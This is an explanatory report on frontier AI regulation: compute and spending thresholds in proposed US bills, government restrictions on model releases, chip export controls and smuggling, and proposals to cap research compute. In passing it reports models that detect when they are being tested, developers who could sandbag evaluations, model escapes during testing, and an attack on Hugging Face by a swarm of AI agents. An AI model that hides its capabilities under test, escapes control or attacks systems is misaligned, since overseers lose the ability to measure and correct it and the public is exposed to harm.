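A company can usually tell in advance whether a compute or money threshold applies to it, because it plans the size of a training run and the FRONTIER Act's money threshold is based on the previous 36 months of accounts, assessed on the first day of each month. Because that threshold depends on past spending, a new company with plenty of investment could train a model above 10^26 operations long before it had spent $1 billion, and until then it would have only the lightest duties. A developer cannot know a new model's capabilities for certain until it has trained and tested the model. An official's decision may come later still, unless the law requires approval before training starts.

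Companies could also evade the triggers in different ways. The FRONTIER Act counts the original training run and later modifications. It does not mention the training of a "teacher" model, which the EU's rules leave out, but training a very large teacher might itself take a company over the threshold. Spending is harder to hide, because the bill includes affiliated companies and ignores how a company classifies costs for accounting or tax purposes. A drawback is that money spent on security and safety tests also counts towards the threshold.

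Revenue is the easiest of these measures to avoid for a well-funded laboratory, which can delay selling anything. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company with less than $50 million in revenue stays out of the upper two tiers however much it spends. Anthropic's framework avoids this problem because either high revenue or high spending is enough for a company to be covered. Capability tests can be unreliable, since some models can detect when they are being tested, and a developer that wanted a low score could run the tests badly. Decisions by officials are vulnerable to lobbying and favouritism. Anthropic's framework lists possible safeguards, such as holding equally capable models to the same standards and letting developers challenge decisions in court.

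Keeping the thresholds up to date may be the hardest problem. The FRONTIER Act requires officials to review its thresholds at least every two years and account for gains in algorithmic efficiency, but it allows them only to raise the thresholds. If training efficiency improves between 2.5-fold and sixfold a year, the compute needed for a given capability will fall by a factor of 6 to 36 over two years. Officials could exclude more models in response, but they could not extend coverage to models below the thresholds that had become dangerous. An earlier bill, described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, also used a threshold of 10^26 operations. It let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition, subject to approval by a joint resolution of Congress.

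Money thresholds are easier to maintain, since a law can index them to inflation. But if small companies learn to build dangerous models cheaply, the thresholds won't cover those companies. A test of what a model can do stays relevant as training methods improve, as long as the people who run it keep making it harder.

### Regulating the company

These comparisons favour regulating mainly companies rather than individual models. A company-based law would place duties on any developer that spent more than a set amount on AI research, and those duties would cover all its advanced work, including experiments and models it never releases. This coverage matters because most of a frontier laboratory's compute goes to work outside its final training runs, and the summer's escapes happened during testing. A company also could not avoid its duties by training a more efficient model.

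None of the proposals with known thresholds goes quite that far. The FRONTIER Act uses company size to decide how heavy the duties are, but they apply only to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and a company's safety framework has to cover only models above that threshold. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* quotes Representative Scott Franklin, one of the sponsors, as saying that the bill focuses on "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models. That may be true of the companies it covers, but if Anthropic has trained even one model above the threshold, it counts as a frontier developer while most of its recent models remain outside the bill's main duties.

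If the law dropped compute completely, it would cover too many companies. A bank or a carmaker could spend $1 billion on AI without building a general-purpose model, and would gain nothing from writing a plan to prevent bioweapons. A low compute threshold, such as Anthropic's 10^25, can exclude such companies while research spending remains the main test for which developers are covered. This combination would still miss a small company with an unusually dangerous model, so the law would also need to let officials add developers based on test results.

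### The administration's practice

The government began to control releases while Congress was still debating these definitions. Bullock dates the change in the White House's attitude to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly does not require a licence. As Axios reported, officials use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models the order covers, so coverage depends on capability.

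On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally apply to goods and technology sent abroad, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice, despite the wording of the order.

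No public account links the withdrawal to a compute threshold. Officials acted against particular models, and their criteria are hard to check because the administration was refusing to release information about the framework in early November, according to The Information. This approach let the government act quickly, without waiting for agreement on a threshold, but other developers could not tell in advance whether they might face similar action. Mowshowitz, who supports a power to stop models immediately, thinks its improvised use against Fable 5 permanently damaged relations with American allies and trust in American technology.

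Hashim and colleagues point out that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize this practice. The July FRONTIER Act would limit it. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Commerce Secretary could suspend a frontier model for 45 days on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk, or for 90 days after a full written finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing and then go to court. The 19-day withdrawal in June would have fit within the 45-day limit. Cimino says Anthropic's draft would leave the existing export-control powers in place.

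FRONTIER's emergency orders would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a frontier model by training compute, so neither the emergency power nor the protection from other such restrictions would apply to a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. If such a model proved dangerous, the government would have to rely on powers like the one it used in June, without the bill's deadlines and hearings. Fable 5 was above the threshold if Nesov's guess about its training compute is right.

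## US export controls on AI chips

The Commerce Department's export controls, which it used against Anthropic's models in June 2026, are meant mainly to keep advanced AI chips from Chinese companies. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has tightened or loosened the rules almost every year since October 2022. China still has far less computing capacity than the United States, but its best open-weight models are only a few months behind the best public American ones.

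### Who can cut off the supply

A lithography machine uses light to print circuit patterns on silicon. A chip factory uses these machines to make the logic chip that does the arithmetic. A packaging plant then joins the logic chip to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feed it data. The result is an AI accelerator, or simply an AI chip. Only a few companies can do each of these jobs well:

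| Product | Main suppliers | Home governments | Chinese alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML; Nikon for older types | Netherlands, Japan | SMEE, far behind |
| Advanced logic chips | TSMC; Samsung and Intel on a smaller scale | Taiwan, South Korea, United States | SMIC |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | CXMT |
| AI accelerator designs | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD | United States | Huawei |

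American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* reports that chips designed by Nvidia made up 67% of the world's AI computing capacity in the last quarter of 2025, those designed by Google 18% and those designed by Amazon 11%. TSMC makes most of the logic chips for all three, so a rule that binds TSMC affects nearly the whole market.

The United States can apply its export controls to TSMC through the foreign direct product rule, under which a foreign manufacturer may need an American licence for products made with American technology, software or equipment. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses machines from American companies such as Applied Materials and Lam Research. For control over lithography machines, the United States depends more on its allies. The Netherlands has never allowed ASML to ship its most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, to China, and in 2023 the Dutch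 and Japanese governments also restricted some older equipment.

SMIC therefore has to print fine patterns with older machines by exposing the same layer several times, which is slower and more expensive. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, according to Epoch AI, compared with about 224 million for the TSMC process used to make Nvidia's Rubin chips. Epoch AI does not expect China to have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

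Controls on chipmaking machines are probably easier to enforce than controls on chips. A smuggler can hide hundreds of chips in ordinary freight, but ASML's most advanced machines are the size of a bus and need regular service from the company.

### Total processing performance

BIS issued its first broad controls on 7 October 2022. It said they were meant to limit China's ability to obtain or make chips for advanced military systems, including weapons of mass destruction, and for human-rights abuses. Exporters needed a licence to send China any chip that exceeded limits on both computing performance and how fast it could exchange data with other chips. BIS would normally refuse the licence.

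The performance measure, which BIS later named total processing performance (TPP), is:

TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × bit length

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes, which offsets the extra speed chips reach with shorter numbers. An H100 does about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800 either way. The 2022 limits were a TPP of 4,800 and a link speed of 600 gigabytes per second. The older A100 was just above the first limit and exactly at the second.

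| Chip | 16-bit speed (trillion FLOP/s) | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | Restricted | Restricted |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 400 | Allowed | Restricted |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 900 | Restricted | Restricted |
| H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 400 | Allowed | Restricted |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 900 | Below the TPP limit | Allowed |

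The 2022 rule applied only to chips that reached both its limits, one on arithmetic speed and one on the speed of links between chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 with slower links but the same arithmetic speed. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s.

BIS closed this gap on 17 October 2023 by dropping the link-speed condition. It also extended the licence requirement to more than 40 other countries, and to companies anywhere whose headquarters or parent company was in China. To stop sellers avoiding the limit by offering two small chips in place of one large one, it added a measure of performance density, the TPP divided by the area of the chip. BIS could then restrict chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 at moderate densities, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 at higher densities.

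Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under these limits. Its TPP is 32 points below 2,400, and its density, about 2.9, is below the 3.2 at which the lower limit of 1,600 would have applied. The H20 has only 15% of an H100's TPP, but TPP does not account for memory. The H20 is much better at inference than its TPP suggests, because much of the time spent generating text goes to reading parameters from memory, which the H20 does faster than the original H100. In December 2024 BIS also restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, which made it harder for Huawei to build its own chips.

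### The AI Diffusion Rule

The 2022 and 2023 rules were about keeping chips from particular countries. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS tried to manage where AI chips went throughout the world. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* divided countries into three tiers:

- The United States and 18 close allies could buy chips without a national limit.
- Most other countries had a cap of 790 million TPP each for 2025 to 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s. Companies that met security conditions could get chips outside the cap.
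- China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes remained effectively shut out.

The cap on the middle tier was about half the size of Colossus 1, which had been the world's largest data centre a few months earlier. The rule would therefore have kept most countries from building a frontier cluster unless their companies accepted American conditions. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the rule's two aims as keeping advanced AI away from malicious actors and making it available to countries and companies willing to accept "certain safety and security mitigations".

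The same rule controlled trained models for the first time. Sending the parameters of a closed model abroad would have required a licence if training took more than 10^26 operations, with exceptions for trusted destinations and companies. Open-weight models were exempt, since anyone could already download them. The 10^26 threshold made more sense here than in a law about dangerous capabilities, because the rule was meant to protect the most advanced American models from theft. In January 2025, few if any models had been trained with that much compute.

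Companies did not have to comply with most of the Diffusion Rule until 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The replacement came eighteen months later, in November 2026, when BIS formally removed most of the rule, including the control on model parameters. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes uncertainty in the meantime about which parts still applied.

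### The H20 and H200 decisions

In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell H20 chips to China. It reversed course in July, and in August President Trump announced that Nvidia would pay the government 15% of its revenue from those sales. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the reversal to a trade deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets, although BIS had justified the control on military grounds.

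Chinese officials had meanwhile begun to discourage companies from buying H20s. According to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*, Nvidia sold none in China in the quarter that ended in July 2025, and its total H20 sales fell by $4 billion from the quarter before.

In December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a much stronger chip, in return for 25% of the revenue. He argued that this would support American jobs and manufacturing. The H200 has more and faster memory than the H100 and does arithmetic at the same speed, which puts its TPP at more than three times the October 2022 limit. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the change into effect on 15 January by replacing a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review of licence applications for chips of this class.

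The conditions, set out in the Federal Register, were meant to give American customers priority. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau could not exceed half of the manufacturer's shipments of that product to US customers. The exporter also had to show that the sales would not take factory capacity away from other customers, and the Chinese buyer had to screen its users to prevent unauthorised remote access.

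Time cites an estimate that this could give Chinese companies access to 890,000 H200s, more than double the number of chips that Chinese manufacturers were expected to make in 2026. The difference is smaller in Epoch AI's later figures. Epoch expects Huawei alone to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, but those chips are weaker and together equal about 880,000 H100s. On that estimate, the permitted H200s would have matched the computing power of Huawei's entire output for the year.

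### Rented chips and the November 2026 rule

Until recently, a Chinese company could legally rent access to chips that US export controls barred it from buying. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that BIS had concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export. A company in Beijing could therefore train a model on restricted Nvidia chips in Malaysia without breaking American law.

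The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows this exception. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies getting around the existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. The rule's text, quoted in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), gives the more specific aim of stopping companies from countries of concern using American chips to train advanced models.

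An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides certain foreign companies with more than 12 million TPP of computing capacity, the equivalent of about 760 H100s. These are companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in Macau, or in China or any other country under an American arms embargo. At the speed per chip that Meta reported for Llama 3.1 405B, 760 H100s would need about four months to match the computation DeepSeek used to pretrain V3, and more than ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP. The limit is low enough to prevent Chinese companies from training a frontier model on one unlicensed rented cluster.

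It does less to limit inference. BIS adds up capacity across data centres only if they are linked, so a Chinese company could apparently rent several hundred chips from each of several unconnected providers. This would work poorly for a large training run but well for serving customers. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to train more at home and run their models abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

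AIAIAI.FYI describes the rule as treating remote access itself as an export, but the lawyers read it more narrowly, as a condition on exporting or transferring the chips. The rule also covers chips that were already abroad if their owner later starts using them for large Chinese customers. Existing data centres with such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, or they may "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's claims about the legal status of these older arrangements could be challenged.

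The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Lutnick found a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers would divert them. Companies headquartered in the US are largely exempt, though the exporter must report the transaction. This brings back a small part of the Diffusion Rule's approach, but applies it to five countries, whereas the Diffusion Rule capped chip exports to most of the world.

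SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of cloud business delayed or cancelled in the first weeks of the rule. Some of those contracts may go ahead later with licences, so the figure is closer to an upper limit on early losses than a measure of the compute China has lost.

### How much computing capacity China has

Estimates of the American advantage vary with what they include. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts it at nine to one, while the writer Dan Wang puts it at roughly seven to one in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies own around 5% of the world's AI compute, which would make the gap wider. Ownership figures exclude capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad, and smuggled chips are hard to count in any total.

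China's own production is small, and it depends on foreign parts. Epoch AI's median estimates for 2026 are:

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips produced | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Output in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |

That makes Huawei's output less than 4% of Nvidia's, and at most 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's range. Testifying to Congress in June 2026, David Feith of the Hudson Institute cited an even lower estimate of 1% to 2% of American production, from the Institute for Progress, a think tank. Huawei's strongest chip, the Ascend 950, does arithmetic about half as fast as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022.

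Memory is the main bottleneck. Of the 1.5 million chips, about 510,000 use high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that Huawei stockpiled before the controls or smuggled in afterwards, about 750,000 use a slower kind of memory, and only about 240,000 use Chinese-made HBM. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. By 2028 it expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable HBM as Chinese factories can supply, and to get 9 times as much computation out of each gigabyte. Without foreign memory, Huawei would therefore still produce about 1% as much compute as Nvidia. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much HBM as China made, it would reach only about 11%.

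Huawei can make up for some of this by connecting more chips. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 of them in one fast network, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. The Ascend 950 also compares better on cost than on speed. If it sells for about $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, it may offer as much memory bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300. But neither advantage solves the shortage of chips. In September 2026, Huawei postponed selling its AI chips abroad because it could not meet demand in China (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*).

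The best evidence of what this means in practice comes from Huawei's flagship AI data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) counted the cooling units in satellite images to estimate how much power the buildings could draw. From that and the number of chips Huawei had sold by the time each building opened, they estimated that it could have installed about 113,000 chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000.

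Cottier and Bye put Horinger's capacity at about 7% of that of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* later estimated the American site's capacity at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, which would lower Horinger's share to about 5.5%. Two other Chinese sites probably match or slightly exceed Horinger, but Cottier and Bye searched China's main data-centre regions and found nothing close to the largest American sites.

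Despite a gap of this size, China can train large models on Chinese chips alone. If Horinger's chips ran as efficiently as Meta's did, the site could do a 10^26 FLOP training run in about five weeks. The run would take longer in practice because Huawei's software is less mature.

It is hard to say how much of the gap the controls caused. Chinese chipmakers were behind before 2022, and American companies would probably have bought most of Nvidia's output anyway. The evidence is better for the controls on lithography and memory, because Epoch AI can trace Huawei's shortages to particular products that Huawei is not allowed to buy. Chinese companies have also kept renting and smuggling finished chips in large quantities, which shows that they would have bought many more if they could.

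### Smuggling, location checks and the Senate hearing

CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. SemiAnalysis now reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached the country. An H100 server draws about 1.25 kilowatts per chip, so 1.5 gigawatts would be about 1.2 million H100s, more than Huawei's output for 2026. The SemiAnalysis figure seems to cover several years and may include newer chips that do more computation per watt. It comes from one company's data and is very uncertain.

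Prosecutors have found only a small part of this trade. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced a case over at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, or about 5,000 chips at $30,000 each. A larger case, from March 2026, involves about $2.5 billion of servers made by the American company Super Micro. The defendants allegedly diverted some of them to China through a buyer in South-East Asia.

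Smuggling can be hard to tell from legal rental. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, rents Nvidia computing to Chinese customers, which American law allowed when Megaspeed built its business. Investigators have looked into whether some of its chips went to China itself. *Nvidia's China saga shows why America should sprint on AI* (Croucher, 2026) reports that the company denies this. Johnson cites reports that Megaspeed's deals with Nvidia were worth $12 billion.

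Megaspeed was one of the main subjects when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. Huang said he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that Nvidia had complied with the rules and was strengthening its safeguards (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. Huang's admission matters because exporters are supposed to check their customers, and the new rule on rented chips depends even more heavily on what an exporter knows.

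Senators also blamed the government. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, asked why the government had let Huang put profits ahead of security (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The committee authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he did not appear voluntarily on 17 December (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

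One proposed remedy is to make the chips report where they are. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require restricted chips to have some means of location verification before export. A simple method works like this:

1. A server at a known location sends the chip a random message.
2. The chip signs the message with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back.
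3. The server measures how long the reply took. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds must have come from less than 1,000 kilometres away.

If the server is in Singapore, a fast enough reply would show that the chip is not in mainland China, because a reply from there would take longer. A smuggler can delay a reply to make the chip seem further away, but cannot make it seem closer without extracting the key or keeping it near the server. A chip that stops replying might be broken or switched off, so someone still has to check in person.

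Location checks would help most with the diversion that prosecutors describe, in which servers go to an approved buyer and then disappear. They would not reveal who is renting a chip that has stayed in its approved location. They could also reduce sales. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain possible security risks in the H20, citing American proposals to track chips.

### Why Chinese models are closer than Chinese chips

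Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best public closed models. In October, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Wang estimates that American laboratories lead by six to nine months overall. These figures exclude the stronger models that American companies have not released, so the true lead is longer.

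A ninefold gap in compute sounds much bigger than a few months, but the frontier moves so fast that it corresponds to less than a year. Suppose that two countries use equally good methods, that one always has nine times as much compute for training, and that both keep growing at the same rate. The follower then reaches each level after:

lag in years = ln(compute gap) / ln(growth in compute × gain in efficiency)

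With training compute growing fivefold a year and efficiency improving sixfold, the lag is ln 9 / ln 30 years, or about eight months. If efficiency improves only 2.5-fold a year, the lag is about ten months. Wang's estimate is close to this, even though the calculation leaves out any advantage from copying.

Several things could shorten the lag further. A single training run depends less on a country's total compute than on how much one developer can devote to it, and leading American companies use most of their compute for experiments and customers. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, which a site like Horinger could manage. Followers can also skip experiments that leaders have already done and learn from the leaders' outputs. Chinese companies have also had rented and smuggled chips. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that the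 shortage has pushed them to get more out of limited compute, with DeepSeek the best-known example.

The shortage is easier to see in what companies can do with a finished model. A laboratory with few chips can train one good model but will struggle to serve it to hundreds of millions of people or run thousands of experiments at once. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Feith cites similar complaints from Alibaba and Tencent.

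Parrack argues that the compute gap will matter more as AI systems do more of the research, because extra chips will then work like extra researchers. If that is right, a short lag today doesn't mean the lag will be short in a few years. But if good methods continue to spread quickly, followers will still benefit from discoveries made with the leader's chips.

### What the controls are for

Supporters argue that controls buy time. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029. Epoch AI's forecasts are consistent with that estimate, but not with the report's claim that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output. A hundredfold increase on Huawei's 2026 output would be 88 million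 H100-equivalents, almost four times what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship this year.

Anthropic calls the controls "incredibly successful" and argues that the government should use the time gained to stay ahead, because powerful AI could help states repress their citizens or upset the balance of power. Because Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, its argument needs to be checked against evidence from other sources, which mostly supports it on chips.

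The controls have also given the government bargaining power, as the deal over H20s and magnets showed. But each use of that power undermines the goal of keeping chips from China, since the United States wins concessions only by allowing sales. Frequent policy reversals also give Chinese buyers a good reason to prefer Huawei, even when Nvidia's chips are better.

Opponents say that the controls speed up the growth of the Chinese chip industry they are meant to hold back. When Nvidia cannot sell its H20 chips in China, domestic rivals can compete for those sales, and developers who write software for Huawei's chips may not return to Nvidia's. A Huawei executive claimed in 2025 that Chinese companies had largely overcome the restrictions on compute. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run some popular models and have begun to be used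 for training.

So far, Huawei's shortages are stronger evidence against this view than the executive's claim is for it. Huawei already has more customers than chips, so demand is not its constraint. Selling H200s to China would take some of those customers away, but more customers would not get Huawei more memory. The argument is stronger in the longer run, because a guaranteed home market helps Chinese manufacturers pay for factories and learn from their mistakes. But China was pursuing self-sufficiency long before 2022 and would be unlikely to stop if the controls ended.

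American companies have so far been able to bear the cost of the controls. The $4 billion fall in H20 sales was equal to about 12% of Nvidia's data-centre computing revenue that quarter, and that revenue was still 50% higher than a year before. As long as other customers buy every advanced chip that TSMC can make, a ban on sales to China mostly changes who gets the chips. The ban would cost American companies far more if demand elsewhere weakened.

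Another criticism is that the controls serve national rivalry more than safety. Their stated aims are mostly about military power and American technological leadership, and they place no safety duties on the American companies that get the chips. Croucher takes Nvidia's troubles as a reason for America to accelerate. The controls may also have affected the kind of models China releases. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) describes a Chinese strategy of open models and rapid adoption, and leaves open whether China chose it freely or adapted to the shortage of chips. Open-weight models are the hardest kind to govern, because users can remove their safeguards. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) points out that American data centres now run many of the Chinese ones, which a rule about who rents chips does not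 prevent.

Parrack makes the best safety argument for the controls, which is that a country with a large lead in compute can slow down with less risk of losing that lead to China. But the lead doesn't improve safety if the government only wants to extend it. The export rules don't require American developers to use the extra time for testing or to limit how much compute they use to build the next model.

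## Proposals to limit the share of compute spent on AI research

Since September 2026, people inside and outside the leading AI companies have proposed slowing AI development by limiting the share of computing capacity that those companies can use to build more capable models. The rest would go to serving customers and to safety work. The companies could still expand their data centres. SB 27, a bill that State Senator Josh Becker introduced in California in December, would make such a limit law from April 2027. OpenAI has proposed another kind of limit, based on pretraining loss.

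### The case for pacing

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave two reasons for slowing AI development. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face by a swarm of AI agents. Amodei thinks a more capable swarm that was no better aligned could have done catastrophic damage, and he worries that such a swarm might exist within 6 to 12 months.

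Some people called for a pause as early as 2023. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. Current models, in Amodei's view, are capable enough to study, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Amodei uses "pacing" to mean giving companies enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators enough time to check them, while training continues.

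The essay sets out three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what its competitors did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. Amodei notes that the second step needs government support because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. The obstacle is presumably competition law, which restricts agreements between rivals. A sequel from November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), lists five principles for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

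*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk responded favourably. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, particularly when the proposal comes from the company that is winning the race and preparing to sell shares. This is a good argument for putting any limit into law and having outsiders check it, but it is irrelevant to whether slowing down is a good idea.

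### Anthropic's figures on its own research

On 17 September Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates compute.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that from 13 to 20 July, safety work took about 6% of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development, and research driven by AI took about 12%. Both are shares of research compute, whereas a cap would apply to research's share of all the compute the company uses. Anthropic cautioned that safety research often needs much less compute than training a frontier model, so 6% of the compute could represent a larger share of the effort.

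IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how Anthropic measured the automation of its AI research. The company sampled about 15,000 research tasks from its July work records and internal messages and sorted them into 378 categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated AI's part in it on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. By August Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, but did none of it with full autonomy. Since Claude supplied both the evidence and the ratings, an outside evaluator would need to check a sample before a regulator could rely on these numbers.

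### How much AI speeds up research

Anthropic's other evidence, in *When AI builds itself*, suggests very large gains. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, and in the second quarter a typical engineer contributed eight times as much code a day as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the Mythos Preview model as without any AI. Anthropic also gives each new model the same test of making a small training program run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up.

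These figures measure parts of the work, and Anthropic says the code figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. An outside estimate of the effect on the models is much lower. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks inside the company, from August to October, examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3.

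The estimate rests largely on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the scores give multiples from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

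Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had redacted material. In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

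Engineers who write eight times as much code still have to wait for chips to run their experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this:

rate of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Labour here includes people and AI agents. Doubling labour alone raises the rate of progress 1.46-fold, while doubling both labour and compute doubles it. A company whose researchers become more productive therefore has good reason to give them more compute. Tadepalli counts that extra compute separately, attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI, and concludes that the result favours rules that restrict research compute.

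METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. That is compatible with this result, because a company can put far more compute into experiments without making its training runs grow any faster. The exponents in the model are rough guesses, so the exact share is uncertain. But if compute matters at all in this way, a limit on research compute would slow even a company with an unlimited supply of AI researchers.

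### Measuring the research share

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how a company could report its research share and how outsiders could check it:

1. The company logs every job that runs on its chips. The log records the type of chip and the hours used, along with details that depend on the job, such as who started it, which model and data it used, and whether the results feed into training.
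2. It converts hours on different chips into one unit, such as hours on an H100, and estimates how much capacity was idle.
3. AI systems and human reviewers classify each job as capabilities work or something else.
4. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with its method, its conversion rates and an estimate of the error. It also describes a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that it classified as something other than capabilities work.
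5. A third-party auditor verifies the disclosure.

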